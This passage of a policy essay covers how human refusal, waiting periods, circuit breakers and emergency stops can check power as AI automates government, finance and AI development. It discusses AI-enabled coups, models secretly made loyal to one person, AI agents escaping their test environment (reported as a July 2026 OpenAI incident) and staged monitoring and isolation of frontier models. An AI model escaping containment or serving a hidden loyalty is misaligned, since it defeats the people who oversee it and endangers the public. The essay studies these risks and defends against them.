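Who pays the reviewers also affects how easy they are to capture. If the purchasing department pays for its own reviewers, it can replace a strict supplier of reviewers with a more lenient one, and suppliers will learn to approve. An audit office with its own budget could instead hire the reviewers for a fixed term, at the same fee whether they approve or refuse.

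Publishing the reasons for each refusal makes blocking riskier. An AI system can write a plausible excuse in seconds, so the reason should name a fact others can check, such as a missing registration. If nobody can confirm that fact, the refusal could lapse after a set time. Publication also lets outsiders notice if one supplier's reviewer keeps rejecting the same bidder.

Published votes can help bribers, however, because they let a lobby check whether it got what it paid for, as the vote-buying models assume it can. Publication makes little difference where everyone has a veto, since a lobby that pays for a block can see that the measure failed. On a panel that decides by majority, the ministry might publish the reasons without showing which reviewer gave them, at least until the contract ends. The audit office would still need the full record to look for patterns.

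Finally, whoever proposes a contract shouldn't choose the evidence the reviewers see. If the purchasing department assembles the file, an outsider who captures only that department can mislead five honest reviewers. Reviewers could instead get the supplier's registration from the public register and its past prices from the treasury. Following Laffont and Martimort, the ministry could also give each reviewer only part of this evidence, but some frauds show up only when somebody compares the parts. An auditor from outside the ministry should therefore see the whole file after the decision.

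## Human refusal as a check on government power

A leader can misuse a government without bribery by ordering officials to do something unlawful. A leader who controls the reviewers' budgets and instructions doesn't need to bribe them. A partial and largely unplanned safeguard is that an order takes many people to carry out, and some of them may refuse.

### How many people an order needs

A president who wants to jail an opponent needs police to make the arrest, a prosecutor to bring charges, a judge to convict and guards to run the prison. The judge has formal power to block the plan. Most of the others don't, but they can still refuse, work slowly, ask for the order in writing or tell a journalist.

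A leader can usually replace one person who refuses, so open refusal works best when many people join in or when the refuser's job is hard to fill. One person is enough to leak an order, though. Suppose everyone who knows about an unlawful order has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. If 500 people have to know, the chance that somebody does is over 99%. If AI does most of the work and only five people have to know, the chance falls to about 5%. Adding 500 AI agents wouldn't raise that chance much if they were all copies of one model, because they would mostly make the same choice.

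In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's White House lawyer, gave the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of hundreds of staff and supporters of George McGovern, Nixon's election opponent. The White House wanted the agency to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz, who agreed that the agency should do nothing. Walters locked the list in a safe and gave it to a congressional tax committee the following year. The committee found no evidence that the agency had targeted the people on it.

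Refusal by two officials was enough here because the agency couldn't easily act without them. But officials don't reliably refuse. From 1969 to 1973, the same agency ran a special unit that collected files on thousands of activists and political groups.

### Algocracy and algoarchy

The law professor Michael Livermore argues that a liberal state depends on this kind of resistance. In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025), he uses "algocracy" for a government in which algorithms support institutions that people still run. In an "algoarchy," automation has removed the points at which officials could resist, so a leader's wishes are carried out directly.

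Livermore thinks that many isolated workers clicking "approve" keep only formal control, even if none of them is careless. He wants to preserve offices where people argue with one another and with their superiors. He thinks even an elected leader should meet some resistance, whereas economists usually worry that officials won't do what their superiors want. Better algorithms don't provide that resistance, and they make it harder to argue for keeping people in these offices.

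Developers already train AI models to refuse some requests, so Livermore's claim that an algorithm "will always salute sharply" is too strong. But the developer or the customer decides which ones the model refuses, whereas Walters didn't need anyone's permission to say no.

Livermore's test case is Albania, which announced that AI would choose the winners of government contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. He thinks this may be defensible, because Albanian procurement has a recognized corruption problem and matching bids to requirements looks like a technical job. But he notes that contracts can also be political. A neutral scoring rule might stop corrupt officials from steering contracts to relatives, but it might also stop contracts from helping a new community gain a place in politics or helping local officials build alliances against the governing coalition. The argument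 for human discretion is weaker for procurement than for policing or benefits, since the governing coalition usually has the most contracts to hand out and would gain most from that discretion.

### Albania's AI minister

Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama announced in September 2025 that an AI system called Diella would join the cabinet and award all public tenders. The government gave no details of how people would oversee it, according to Reuters' *Albania appoints AI bot as minister to tackle corruption*.

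Diella doesn't appear to award any contracts yet. In a November 2026 video, its avatar presented a new centralized purchasing system but described its work as helping citizens with online services. JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 electronically sealed documents. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reported that Rama also announced a second assistant, Gjoni, for the new purchasing system. The IT expert Besmir Semanaj told DW there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker.

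In a more favourable account, reported by the news site Charter 97, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations said in December 2025 that Diella had made procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the record. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) still described help with evaluating tenders as something Rama had promised for the future.

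The investigation in that headline concerns AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior AKSHI officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. The accusation doesn't show that anyone has tampered with Diella. But if Diella starts scoring bids, the people who maintain it will be worth bribing, and there may be no procurement clerk left to notice the tampering and complain.

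### A president's preferences in every office

The US government has nearly 3 million employees, far more than a president can supervise. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that this difficulty has always limited presidents more than the Constitution has, and that AI removes it. The title refers to unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch.

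Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, describes how a president could use AI to oversee federal agencies. Developers would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies would run every memo and recommendation through it. A president can follow perhaps 20 or 30 issues personally, but the model could predict what the president would think about wetlands permits or organic labels. Staff could occasionally check a sample of its predictions with the president.

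In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, set a small precedent when it used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email that offered them a way to resign. Screening every decision is a much larger task, but Rozenshtein thinks the technology for it either exists or will within a few years.

Rozenshtein also expects AI to change the effect of existing laws. Congress set harsh penalties for some offences assuming that officials would ignore minor violations. If a president had AI find everyone who had overstayed a visa and open a case against each of them, the law would become much harsher than Congress intended, without a vote to change it.

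The US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, agrees that AI could concentrate presidential power but expects it to happen differently. The government would send information up to a single system that advises the president, instead of sending the president's views down to every office. Separate agents might cover defence, diplomacy and the treasury, and report to a central hub. Most current limits on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president doesn't legally have to follow. DiNapoli thinks the remaining limits would include constitutional privacy rights, the law on presidential records and perhaps a duty to make some decisions in person.

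Rozenshtein's model overrides the judgment of people who carry out orders, while DiNapoli's leaves those people in place but makes it harder for them to stall by keeping quiet or sending up a vague summary. DiNapoli's model could also replace the advisers who might have objected or resigned. Protecting only front-line staff's ability to refuse would therefore leave an institution exposed to DiNapoli's model.

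### Soldiers who always obey

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers the most extreme case, a coup carried out with AI. Even dictators need other people to fight, govern and work for them. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies seldom had one, because their soldiers stayed loyal to democratic institutions and expected other soldiers to do the same. A leader whose robots and drones obeyed no one else wouldn't have to persuade any soldiers.

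Davidson and colleagues expect armed forces to be cautious, but describe how a cautious army could still end up with such weapons. Developers might train military AI to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to want obedience, and a threat of war leaves little time to test unusual orders. A coup also wouldn't require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene.

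After a coup, strikes and civil disobedience may have less effect if AI can do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could replace even the people who supported the coup.

These scenarios depend on AI that outperforms top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers. They show how a coup could happen, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is. Others doubt that AI will replace so many officials. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, would not bring a truly post-human bureaucracy.

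A leader wouldn't have to replace everyone, though. In the earlier example, cutting the number of people who know about an order from 500 to 50 lowers the chance of exposure from over 99% to about 40%.

### When refusal defeats the voters

Rozenshtein considers the democratic case for full presidential control and rejects it. The whole country elects the president, and voters can remove a president but not an official who quietly stalls the president's programme. An AI system that applied the president's preferences to every decision might therefore seem to make government as accountable as possible. One weakness in this argument is that voters also elect Congress, which writes the laws that officials apply. Another is that nobody voted on the thousands of presidential opinions that a model might infer.

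The objection to unelected resistance is still serious, because officials also refuse good orders. For decades, county registrars in the American South used their discretion over literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, in defiance of the Constitution. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 helped those citizens by suspending the tests and letting the federal government bypass the registrars, with federal examiners registering voters directly.

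Resistance can also add up when nearly every official cooperates. If a lawful policy needs 500 officials and each has an independent 0.1% chance of obstructing it, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will. A single obstruction may only delay the policy. But an official who works slowly doesn't have to give a reason, so voters can't tell whether the cause is principle, self-interest or an ordinary backlog.

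Slow government most harms the people who depend on it. In *Recoding America* (2023), Jennifer Pahlka, a former White House technology official, describes helping California deal with more than a million stuck unemployment claims in 2020. One claims processor was still "the new guy" after 17 years because the rules took so long to learn. Hiring more staff slowed the work further because experienced processors had to stop and train them.

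In *The Procedure Fetish* (2019), the law professor Nicholas Bagley argues more generally that extra procedure can wear government agencies down and favour well-funded groups that know how to use it. Lawyers tend to assume that it makes agencies more legitimate and harder to capture. Bagley's complaint is close to Fukuyama's about vetocracy.

Pahlka and Bagley mostly criticize rules, however, and a government can cut rules without removing anyone's ability to refuse. California's claims processors were following instructions that hardly anyone could follow quickly, not resisting the governor. The state could simplify those instructions, or have AI apply them, and still keep people who could refuse to cut off a political opponent's benefits.

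### Who gets to read the records

AI could also make officials easier to audit. Dean handed Walters the list in private, but an instruction to an AI system can leave a record that investigators can search.

Nicholas Caputo, who studies AI governance, warned in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) that people may not understand an AI system's decisions or know whether it serves their interests. But in a later essay for the magazine Pax Machina, Caputo argued that AI could make bureaucracy "scrutable," so that outsiders could see how it reaches decisions.

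In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, the economist James Broughel (2026) replied that the reasons an agency gives in public often aren't its real reasons. He expects AI to produce only better-looking justifications unless officials also have better incentives. His example is the US requirement that agencies invite and consider public comments on proposed regulations. Congress's audit office surveyed 52 program offices, and almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes.

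A detailed public comment used to take time and expertise, so it was a sign that the sender had something at stake. AI can now write one for almost nothing. If officials respond by ignoring comments in general, people with real knowledge will stop sending them. Fake comments were already a problem in 2017. The New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a proposal that year to repeal internet regulations were fake.

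In an answer published with the reply, Caputo agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reform is probably necessary. He suggests that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to check agencies directly, which might create those incentives.

Whether auditing restrains a president depends largely on who can read the records. A log that would let a court find an unlawful order would also let the president's staff find the officials who objected to it. If only the president's staff can read the log, auditing makes officials more obedient without restraining the president. An inspector or court would need access to both the president's instructions and the decisions officials made under them, without needing the president's permission.

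### A state too strong or too weak

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A "despotic Leviathan" would use AI to watch and control its citizens, while an "absent Leviathan" would lose its legitimacy as private groups with AGI became more capable than the government.

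Keeping every government job human could leave the government too weak to do its work. If companies used thousands of AI agents to find tax loopholes and file appeals while the tax office relied on clerks, the clerks would be free to refuse unlawful orders but might be unable to collect much tax. In a summary for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Bullock recommends a mixture of people and AI, with automated decisions that people can audit. The harder problem is deciding what should refuse unlawful orders where AI does replace people.

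### AI agents that refuse unlawful orders

One option is to build refusal into the AI. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should serve their superiors only within the law. Older proposals would have required programmers to translate statutes into code, but current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts. O'Keefe and colleagues would also place legal duties on the agents themselves.

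An agent like this could be more dependable than a frightened official, since it has no job or pension to lose. But somebody has to decide what counts as unlawful. If the agent accepts the government's own legal opinions, a president can look for a government lawyer who will approve the order. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that their opinion allowed brutal interrogations. An agent that predicts how courts would rule depends less on the president, but courts may not have considered a similar order.

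The Nixon list would have been a difficult case because Congress didn't specifically ban the White House from requesting audits of particular taxpayers until 1998. In 1972, an agent would have had to rely on broader constitutional principles. Davidson and colleagues see a similar gap in AI development, where secretly making a model loyal to one person may not be illegal. They therefore want AI systems to refuse to help with that whatever the law says.

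Some refusals that people now admire were illegal. Americans who sheltered people escaping slavery broke the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, and an agent that always obeyed the law would have helped enforce it.

Whoever can retrain or replace the agent can also remove its refusals. Davidson and colleagues are somewhat reassured that a government can't rewrite an AI supplier's terms of service on its own. Rozenshtein points out that this doesn't help when the model is openly available, as Llama is, because its developer can't stop the government from using it. A statute would be harder to change, but a president could veto it or interpret it narrowly.

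A legislature could require its own consent, or a court's, before anyone weakened the refusal rules in government AI. But a badly written rule would also be hard to correct. If every agency used the same model, one misreading of a benefits law could stop payments across the country on the same day.

### Several systems under separate control

Davidson and colleagues also recommend dividing control. Armed forces would develop their AI with the help of several independent AI projects, and no one person could command enough of this AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need approval from several senior ones, and judges might have a veto.

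Using separate suppliers helps against a secret loyalty inserted by one company's staff, but much less against a president who can lawfully give orders to all the systems. In that case, dividing command matters more, and each part of the force has to be small. If a few battalions can carry out a coup while everyone else stands aside, splitting an automated army into three equal parts may leave each part large enough to carry one out.

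Each supplier's model would assess separately whether an order was lawful. Disagreement between the models would be a useful warning, but the army would need a rule for handling it. Like the procurement ministry, it would have to choose between giving every supplier a veto and holding a vote that could overrule the one system that was right.

The arrangement also needs protection from the people it restrains. A head of state might cancel a supplier's contract or merge the commands during an emergency. Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader could remove many of their safeguards. They argue that the safeguards would still help, because other powerful people would lose influence and might resist their removal, and because some leaders would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

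### Posts kept for their power to refuse

A government could instead keep people in certain jobs because they can refuse, even if AI does the work more cheaply. The best candidates are jobs in which one order can do irreversible harm to a person or an election, such as making arrests, using lethal force and certifying votes. These officials would judge for themselves whether an order was lawful, and a court could correct them later. This allows for moral judgment that a rule about legality leaves out, but it also allows officials to act on prejudice, as the Southern registrars did.

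Whoever hires and fires these officials can weaken the check. In October 1973 the attorney general and the deputy attorney general both refused to fire the prosecutor who was investigating Nixon. The third in line fired him the same evening. The refusals didn't save the prosecutor's job, but they were public, and the outcry helped start the impeachment inquiry. A lone official in an automated department would be even easier to replace, and might have no colleagues who understood why they refused.

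So the posts need to come in groups, and the officials who hold them need some protection from dismissal and real work that keeps them informed. The 20 officials who read a tenth of the procurement ministry's contracts could be one such group, if they also had the power to suspend the AI purchasing system. Suppose each official has an independent 10% chance of noticing and acting on a serious abuse, and a 5% chance each year of suspending the system by mistake.

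| Officials needed to suspend the system | Chance of stopping the abuse | Chance of at least one mistaken suspension in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 64% |
| Two, acting together | 61% | 26% |

The second row assumes that two officials who make the mistake in the same year would act on it together, so it probably overstates the risk. Requiring two officials also gives each one someone to argue with before acting. To limit the damage to voters' choices, the ministry could make the officials publish their reasons and let the minister restart the system publicly, under the minister's name. An unlawful order could then still go ahead, but the minister couldn't keep it secret or blame it on the software.

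## Waiting periods and emergency stops in institutions run by software

If a minister has to restart a suspended purchasing system in public, they can't hide an unlawful order, but the order may still do its harm within minutes. Software can pay a supplier or cut off a benefit before anyone outside the ministry hears about the decision. A compulsory waiting period gives other people a chance to act first, as does a way to stop the system partway.

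### What a delay adds to a vote

A vote uses only the panel members' judgment and what they know at the time. Waiting before acting on the result gives people outside the panel time to respond. If the ministry publishes the hospital-bed award and holds the payment for a week, a rival bidder may notice that the winner's certificate is forged, a hospital manager may object that the beds won't fit in the lifts, and a subcontractor who distrusts the winner can pull out.

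Each extra day of waiting saves less than the one before. Suppose one in 100,000 approved contracts is bad and costs 10 million euros, so the expected loss is 100 euros per contract. If outsiders have a 10% chance each day of exposing a bad contract that nobody has exposed yet, the first day of waiting saves 10 euros per contract, the seventh about 5.30 and the eighth about 4.80. If each day's delay costs 5 euros per contract, a ministry should wait seven days, which would expose about 52% of the bad contracts. A thirty-day wait would expose 96%, but it would cost 150 euros per contract and save only 96.

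This assumes that exposing a bad contract prevents the loss, which is true only if somebody can cancel the payment. If nobody can, a waiting period gives people time to leave but no way to stop the payment.

A fixed waiting period applies to every action of a certain type. It doesn't require anyone to recognize the danger in advance, but it delays good actions as long as bad ones. An automatic halt stops the system when a measurement crosses a threshold, for example when a ministry's agents spend more in an hour than they usually spend in a week. It can act before a person finishes reading the warning, but only against a danger that somebody thought to measure.

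A manual stop depends on a person's decision, as when an AI company pauses a training run. An official can respond to a rumour or an odd-looking name that no threshold covers. But the official has to be awake and willing to act, and could misuse the power.

### Inefficiency on purpose

*Desirable Inefficiency*, a 2018 law review article by Ohm and Frankle, collects cases in which engineers deliberately wasted time, which programmers learn to treat as a fault. The stock exchange IEX delays every order by 350 microseconds by sending it through 38 miles of coiled cable. The delay is meant to make trading fairer by reducing the advantage of high-frequency traders, whose computers profit from tiny differences in speed. Those traders say IEX is being unfair.

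A system with a deliberate delay has a basic task, such as matching buyers with sellers, and a further aim, such as fairness, that is hard to write directly into code. The delay looks wasteful only when judged by the basic task alone. Ohm and Frankle acknowledge that an economist might call the system efficient at pursuing a different goal.

A good delay slows harmful users much more than legitimate ones. An iPhone makes people wait longer as they enter more wrong passcodes. An owner who mistypes the code loses little time, but a thief who had to wait an hour between guesses would need more than a century to try every six-digit code.

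Regulators could also adjust a delay more easily than a ban. Ohm and Frankle suggest holding back facial recognition results for an hour, as if the computer were on Mars, so that a predator couldn't use them to win a child's trust in a playground. Regulators could lengthen the delay to eight hours, as if the computer were on Neptune, if an hour proved too short, or cut it to 1.3 seconds, as if it were on the Moon, if an hour proved too long.

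Ohm and Frankle don't recommend delays everywhere, and a delay works badly when the legitimate use is as urgent as the harmful one. For example, a one-hour delay would also hold up police looking for a missing child. Anyone who can adjust the delay can also set it to zero, so an institution that relies on a delay should control who may change it.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have the longest experience with automatic halts. On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%, and the next year US exchanges introduced "circuit breakers" to suspend trading during a steep fall. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by US exchanges and their advisers, describes how the exchanges have changed the thresholds several times since.

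| Rules adopted | Fall that stops trading | Usual length of halt |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points, then 400 (about 12% and 19%) | 1 hour, then 2 hours |
| January 1997 | 350 points, then 550 (about 5.4% and 8.5%) | 30 minutes, then 1 hour |
| April 1998 | 10%, 20%, 30% | 1 hour, 2 hours, rest of the day |
| 2012 | 7%, 13%, 20% | 15 minutes, 15 minutes, rest of the day |

The early thresholds went out of date because they were set in points. As share prices rose, a 350-point fall became a smaller percentage of the index. On October 27, 1997, a fall of only 4.54% stopped trading, and the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed after half an hour, but 24 minutes later the index reached the second threshold and the exchanges closed for the day. As prices and workloads grow, a ministry that sets a spending limit for its AI agents in euros will have the same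 problem.

The exchanges then raised the thresholds so high that the next emergency did not reach them. On May 6, 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and recovered within minutes. Some shares briefly traded for one cent, but share trading never stopped because the first threshold was a 10% fall.

A smaller safeguard did operate that day, when CME, a Chicago futures exchange, automatically paused trading in its E-mini contract for five seconds. The contract tracks the S&P 500 share index. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it had fallen 5% in four and a half minutes, and after the pause selling pressure eased and prices stabilized. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting buyers enter the orders that led to the recovery. Although CME was praising its own system, the timing is consistent with its claim.

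An institution that wants people to review what its AI agents are doing needs a pause long enough for people to read the evidence. Five seconds, though a long time for trading software, is too short for that.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, US share trading hit the 7% threshold and halted four times in ten days. The share exchanges stopped automatically, but CME's staff halted futures by hand after hearing the news on a conference call. That took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts traded during those delays.

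### Whether a coming halt speeds up selling

An investor who may need cash the same day has a reason to sell before a trading halt makes selling impossible. If many investors think this way, prices will fall faster as they approach the threshold for a halt. Researchers call this the magnet effect.

China's experience is the usual example. From January 4, 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move stopped it for the day. On the first day, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 pm, then reached 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, trading lasted only 29 minutes, including the halt, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016).

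The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening and said the breaker had amplified volatility. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), a bulletin from a Finnish research institute, notes that these thresholds would have stopped trading 20 times the previous summer. It also attributes part of that week's selling to the approaching end of a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders.

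Later studies support the regulator's view. Wong, Kong and Li (2020), in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, found a magnet effect in minute-to-minute movements of the index and individual shares. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and added to volatility. But the circuit breaker operated on only two days, so neither study has much data.

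The American evidence is mixed. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who fear being unable to sell during a halt, and compares the model's predictions with E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to a halt, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased. The approaching halt may not have been the cause, because markets that have already fallen far enough to be near a halt are usually turbulent.

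The exchanges' working group found no magnet effect in March 2020. It noted that on all four days the market kept falling after the 7% halt but never reached 13%, so neither threshold seems to have attracted it. This is weak evidence because a magnet effect would appear before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening. The World Federation of Exchanges, in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, examined trading before the halts and found that traders became less aggressive. However, the federation represents exchanges, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample.

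I think the magnet effect is real but depends heavily on the design. China's second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. The American thresholds of October 1997 were also close together, and the exchanges later suspected that this had added to the selling. In 2020 a halt lasted only 15 minutes, and the next threshold was six percentage points away.

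In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, who helped create the model, recommends wider thresholds for markets that normally move more. He also wants regulators to look for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on prices alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* similarly finds, in theory, that a halt triggered by volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered by price.

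Trading halts can be frequent in turbulent markets, as South Korea shows. Its exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when an index falls 8% and again at 15%, and closes for the day at 20%, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The fall has to last more than a minute, so a momentary error doesn't stop the market. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported that the halt on July 29, 2026 was the eighth of the year, and Silva's *How Kospi Circuit Breakers Halt Trading* (2026) describes another on October 15. Either the year was exceptional or 8% is now too low a threshold for that market.

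### Two organizations that run on code

Some organizations already leave nearly all execution to software. For example, some groups use a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, to hold money under rules written as code. Members vote with digital tokens. If a proposal passes, the code carries it out, and usually no bank can reverse the payment.

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency, had an emergency procedure that let proposals take effect after 24 hours if they had two-thirds of the votes, according to the security firm Halborn. In April 2022 a thief submitted a proposal to hand over Beanstalk's funds and waited 24 hours. The thief then took a flash loan, which a borrower must repay within the same transaction, and used it to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes. The proposal passed and took effect at once.

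CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the loss at about $182 million, of which the thief kept $76 million. LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit* gives the normal waiting period as seven days. After the theft, Beanstalk could do little except ask for the money back. Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that it offered the thief a reward for returning 90%.

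Beanstalk had a 24-hour delay, but it came before the vote. Members could read the proposal while it lacked the votes to pass, but they had no time to object or leave once it had enough.

Compound, a lending service, also delayed proposals after they passed. Its documentation describes a two-day review and a three-day vote, after which a program called a "timelock" held approved changes for two more days before they took effect. According to Blockworks, the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

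In September 2021 an upgrade to Compound introduced an error that paid some users far too much of its token, COMP. The founder, Robert Leshner, said in The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* that nobody could switch the payments off and that any change would take seven days. He put the worst case at 280,000 COMP, then worth about $80 million. By October 3 users had taken 354,000 COMP, worth more than $110 million, according to CoinMarketCap. They had returned 117,000, leaving a net loss of about $74 million.

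According to Compound's newsletter, the repair passed by 1,037,107 votes to 0 and took effect on October 8, nine days after the first reports. The faulty upgrade had gone through the same compulsory process, and nobody stopped it during the delay. The same required delay then held back the repair.

Tally, a newsletter about this kind of voting, soon afterwards discussed possible remedies, including a fast track with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk's emergency route was much like this, and the thief used it about six months later. The comparison isn't exact, because Compound recorded each member's votes before voting opened, so a loan repaid within a single transaction would probably have given the borrower no votes there.

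An emergency power that could stop payments but not make them would have been useless to Beanstalk's thief and could have limited Compound's loss on the first day. However, stopping Compound's payments would also have affected other services that relied on them. Compound's members considered a temporary stop, but the proposal was cancelled.

Arbitrum, another blockchain network, has an elected 12-member Security Council for emergencies, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH* (2026). In April 2026, thieves took about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO. The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) reports that the council froze about $71 million of it late on April 20, a day or two after the theft. Releasing the money requires a further decision by Arbitrum's wider governance.

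The frozen ETH was roughly a quarter of the stolen money. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reported that the thieves then began moving other funds to Bitcoin, so even a fast emergency stop protects only the funds it can freeze.

The council can do more than order an emergency stop. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains that the council briefly changed the network's software to move the funds, then restored the original. The council could presumably use the same power to take an innocent user's money, which gives people a reason to bribe its members.

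### When waiting is the danger

Compound's users kept collecting money during the waiting period for the repair. A security flaw in ordinary software creates a similar problem, because attackers can use it until somebody installs a fix.

AI can add to the backlog of unrepaired software flaws if it finds them faster than people can repair them. Suppose AI tools report 100 real flaws a week in a government's software, and its staff can repair 80. The backlog grows by 20 a week and passes 1,000 within a year. If every finished repair also has to wait a week for approval, another 80 flaws remain open at any given time even though their fixes are ready. Removing the wait would close those 80 quickly, but only more repair capacity would stop the backlog from growing.

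A hurried repair can contain a new fault. The ministry could test each repair on a few machines first and keep the old version ready to restore. A bad repair would then be easier to undo, so the ministry would need less time to examine each repair beforehand.

Approval committees can cause long delays without anyone deciding that delay would be useful. Stanford Law School's *A Paralysis Prescription* criticizes a consultancy's advice that companies adopting generative AI should set up at least seven committees or other oversight structures. If each meets monthly or quarterly and can block a project, even a modest project may take many months. The article also warns that members may give only superficial reviews because they assume another committee has looked closely, which is the social shirking that Sagan described among guards. It accepts deliberate friction in fields such as health care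 and finance, provided the organization has thought about its reasons for wanting it.

Much of this delay comes from committees reviewing a file one after another. Suppose four committees each meet once a month and decide at the first meeting after a file arrives. If they take turns, the average wait is about two months. If all four receive the file on the same day, the last decision comes after about 24 days on average, and each committee still has its veto.

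Time in a queue also adds little safety if nobody outside the committees knows about the proposal. A seven-day public notice might expose more problems than two months of waiting on four committees' agendas. An institution that can't shorten the queue could publish the proposal at the start, so that outsiders can examine it while it waits.

### Stopping faster than starting

These cases suggest that harder-to-undo actions should have longer waiting periods, and that stopping a system should be quicker and need fewer people than starting or restarting it.

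Beanstalk broke the rule by allowing an irreversible payment immediately after a vote. Compound followed the rule by making new code wait, but it also made stopping payments as slow as changing the code. Under the rule, a small group could have suspended the payments on the first day while the members reviewed the repair at their usual pace. Arbitrum's freeze fits the rule better because 12 people could impose it quickly and lifting it takes a wider decision, though their power should be narrower.

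In stock markets, the five-second pause in 2010 is evidence for quick stops, but China's halts may have increased the panic by preventing investors from selling. Stopping can also do irreversible harm. If a benefits agency halts its payments because the software looks faulty, some people won't be able to pay their rent. A safe stop there might mean repeating last month's payments until staff have checked the new ones.

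An institution has to decide in advance what will happen during a stop and how long it can last. People are less likely to rush to leave if they know the stop will be short.

The procurement ministry could apply the rule only to payments. Its agents could choose a bed supplier in a morning, but the ministry wouldn't pay until seven days after it published the award. For an urgent purchase, it could pay sooner into an account that the supplier can't withdraw from until the beds arrive.

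Any one of the 20 officials who read contracts could freeze payments for two days, but couldn't redirect them. If each has a 5% chance of freezing payments by mistake in a year, the ministry should expect about one mistaken freeze a year. It would delay roughly 5,500 payments and cost at most 55,000 euros, while one bad contract costs 10 million. A second official would have to agree to any extension, so one person couldn't keep the hospitals waiting indefinitely.

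## Reviews, vetoes and pauses in AI development

An AI company may be unable to undo the harm if a model breaks out during training or a released model helps someone build a weapon, whereas a ministry that freezes a payment by mistake can release it two days later. Since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, the leading companies have added several ways to stop a model, most of them controlled by people inside the companies.

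### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI set out its current arrangements for "frontier" models, those among the most capable in existence, in *Managing frontier AI risk* on November 18, 2026. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). A model moves from research to staff use and then to public release, and OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move.

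| Stage | Where the model works | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated computing environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In employees' real work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Release | With customers and the public | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI trains frontier models without internet access because it doesn't yet trust alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) to prevent harm during research on its own. Once staff start using a model, it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. The review before internal use is therefore at least as important as the one before release, because a badly behaved model with access to source code could interfere with the systems meant to control it.

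Before using a model internally, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. Before release, it runs more tests and brings in outside testers for its most capable models.

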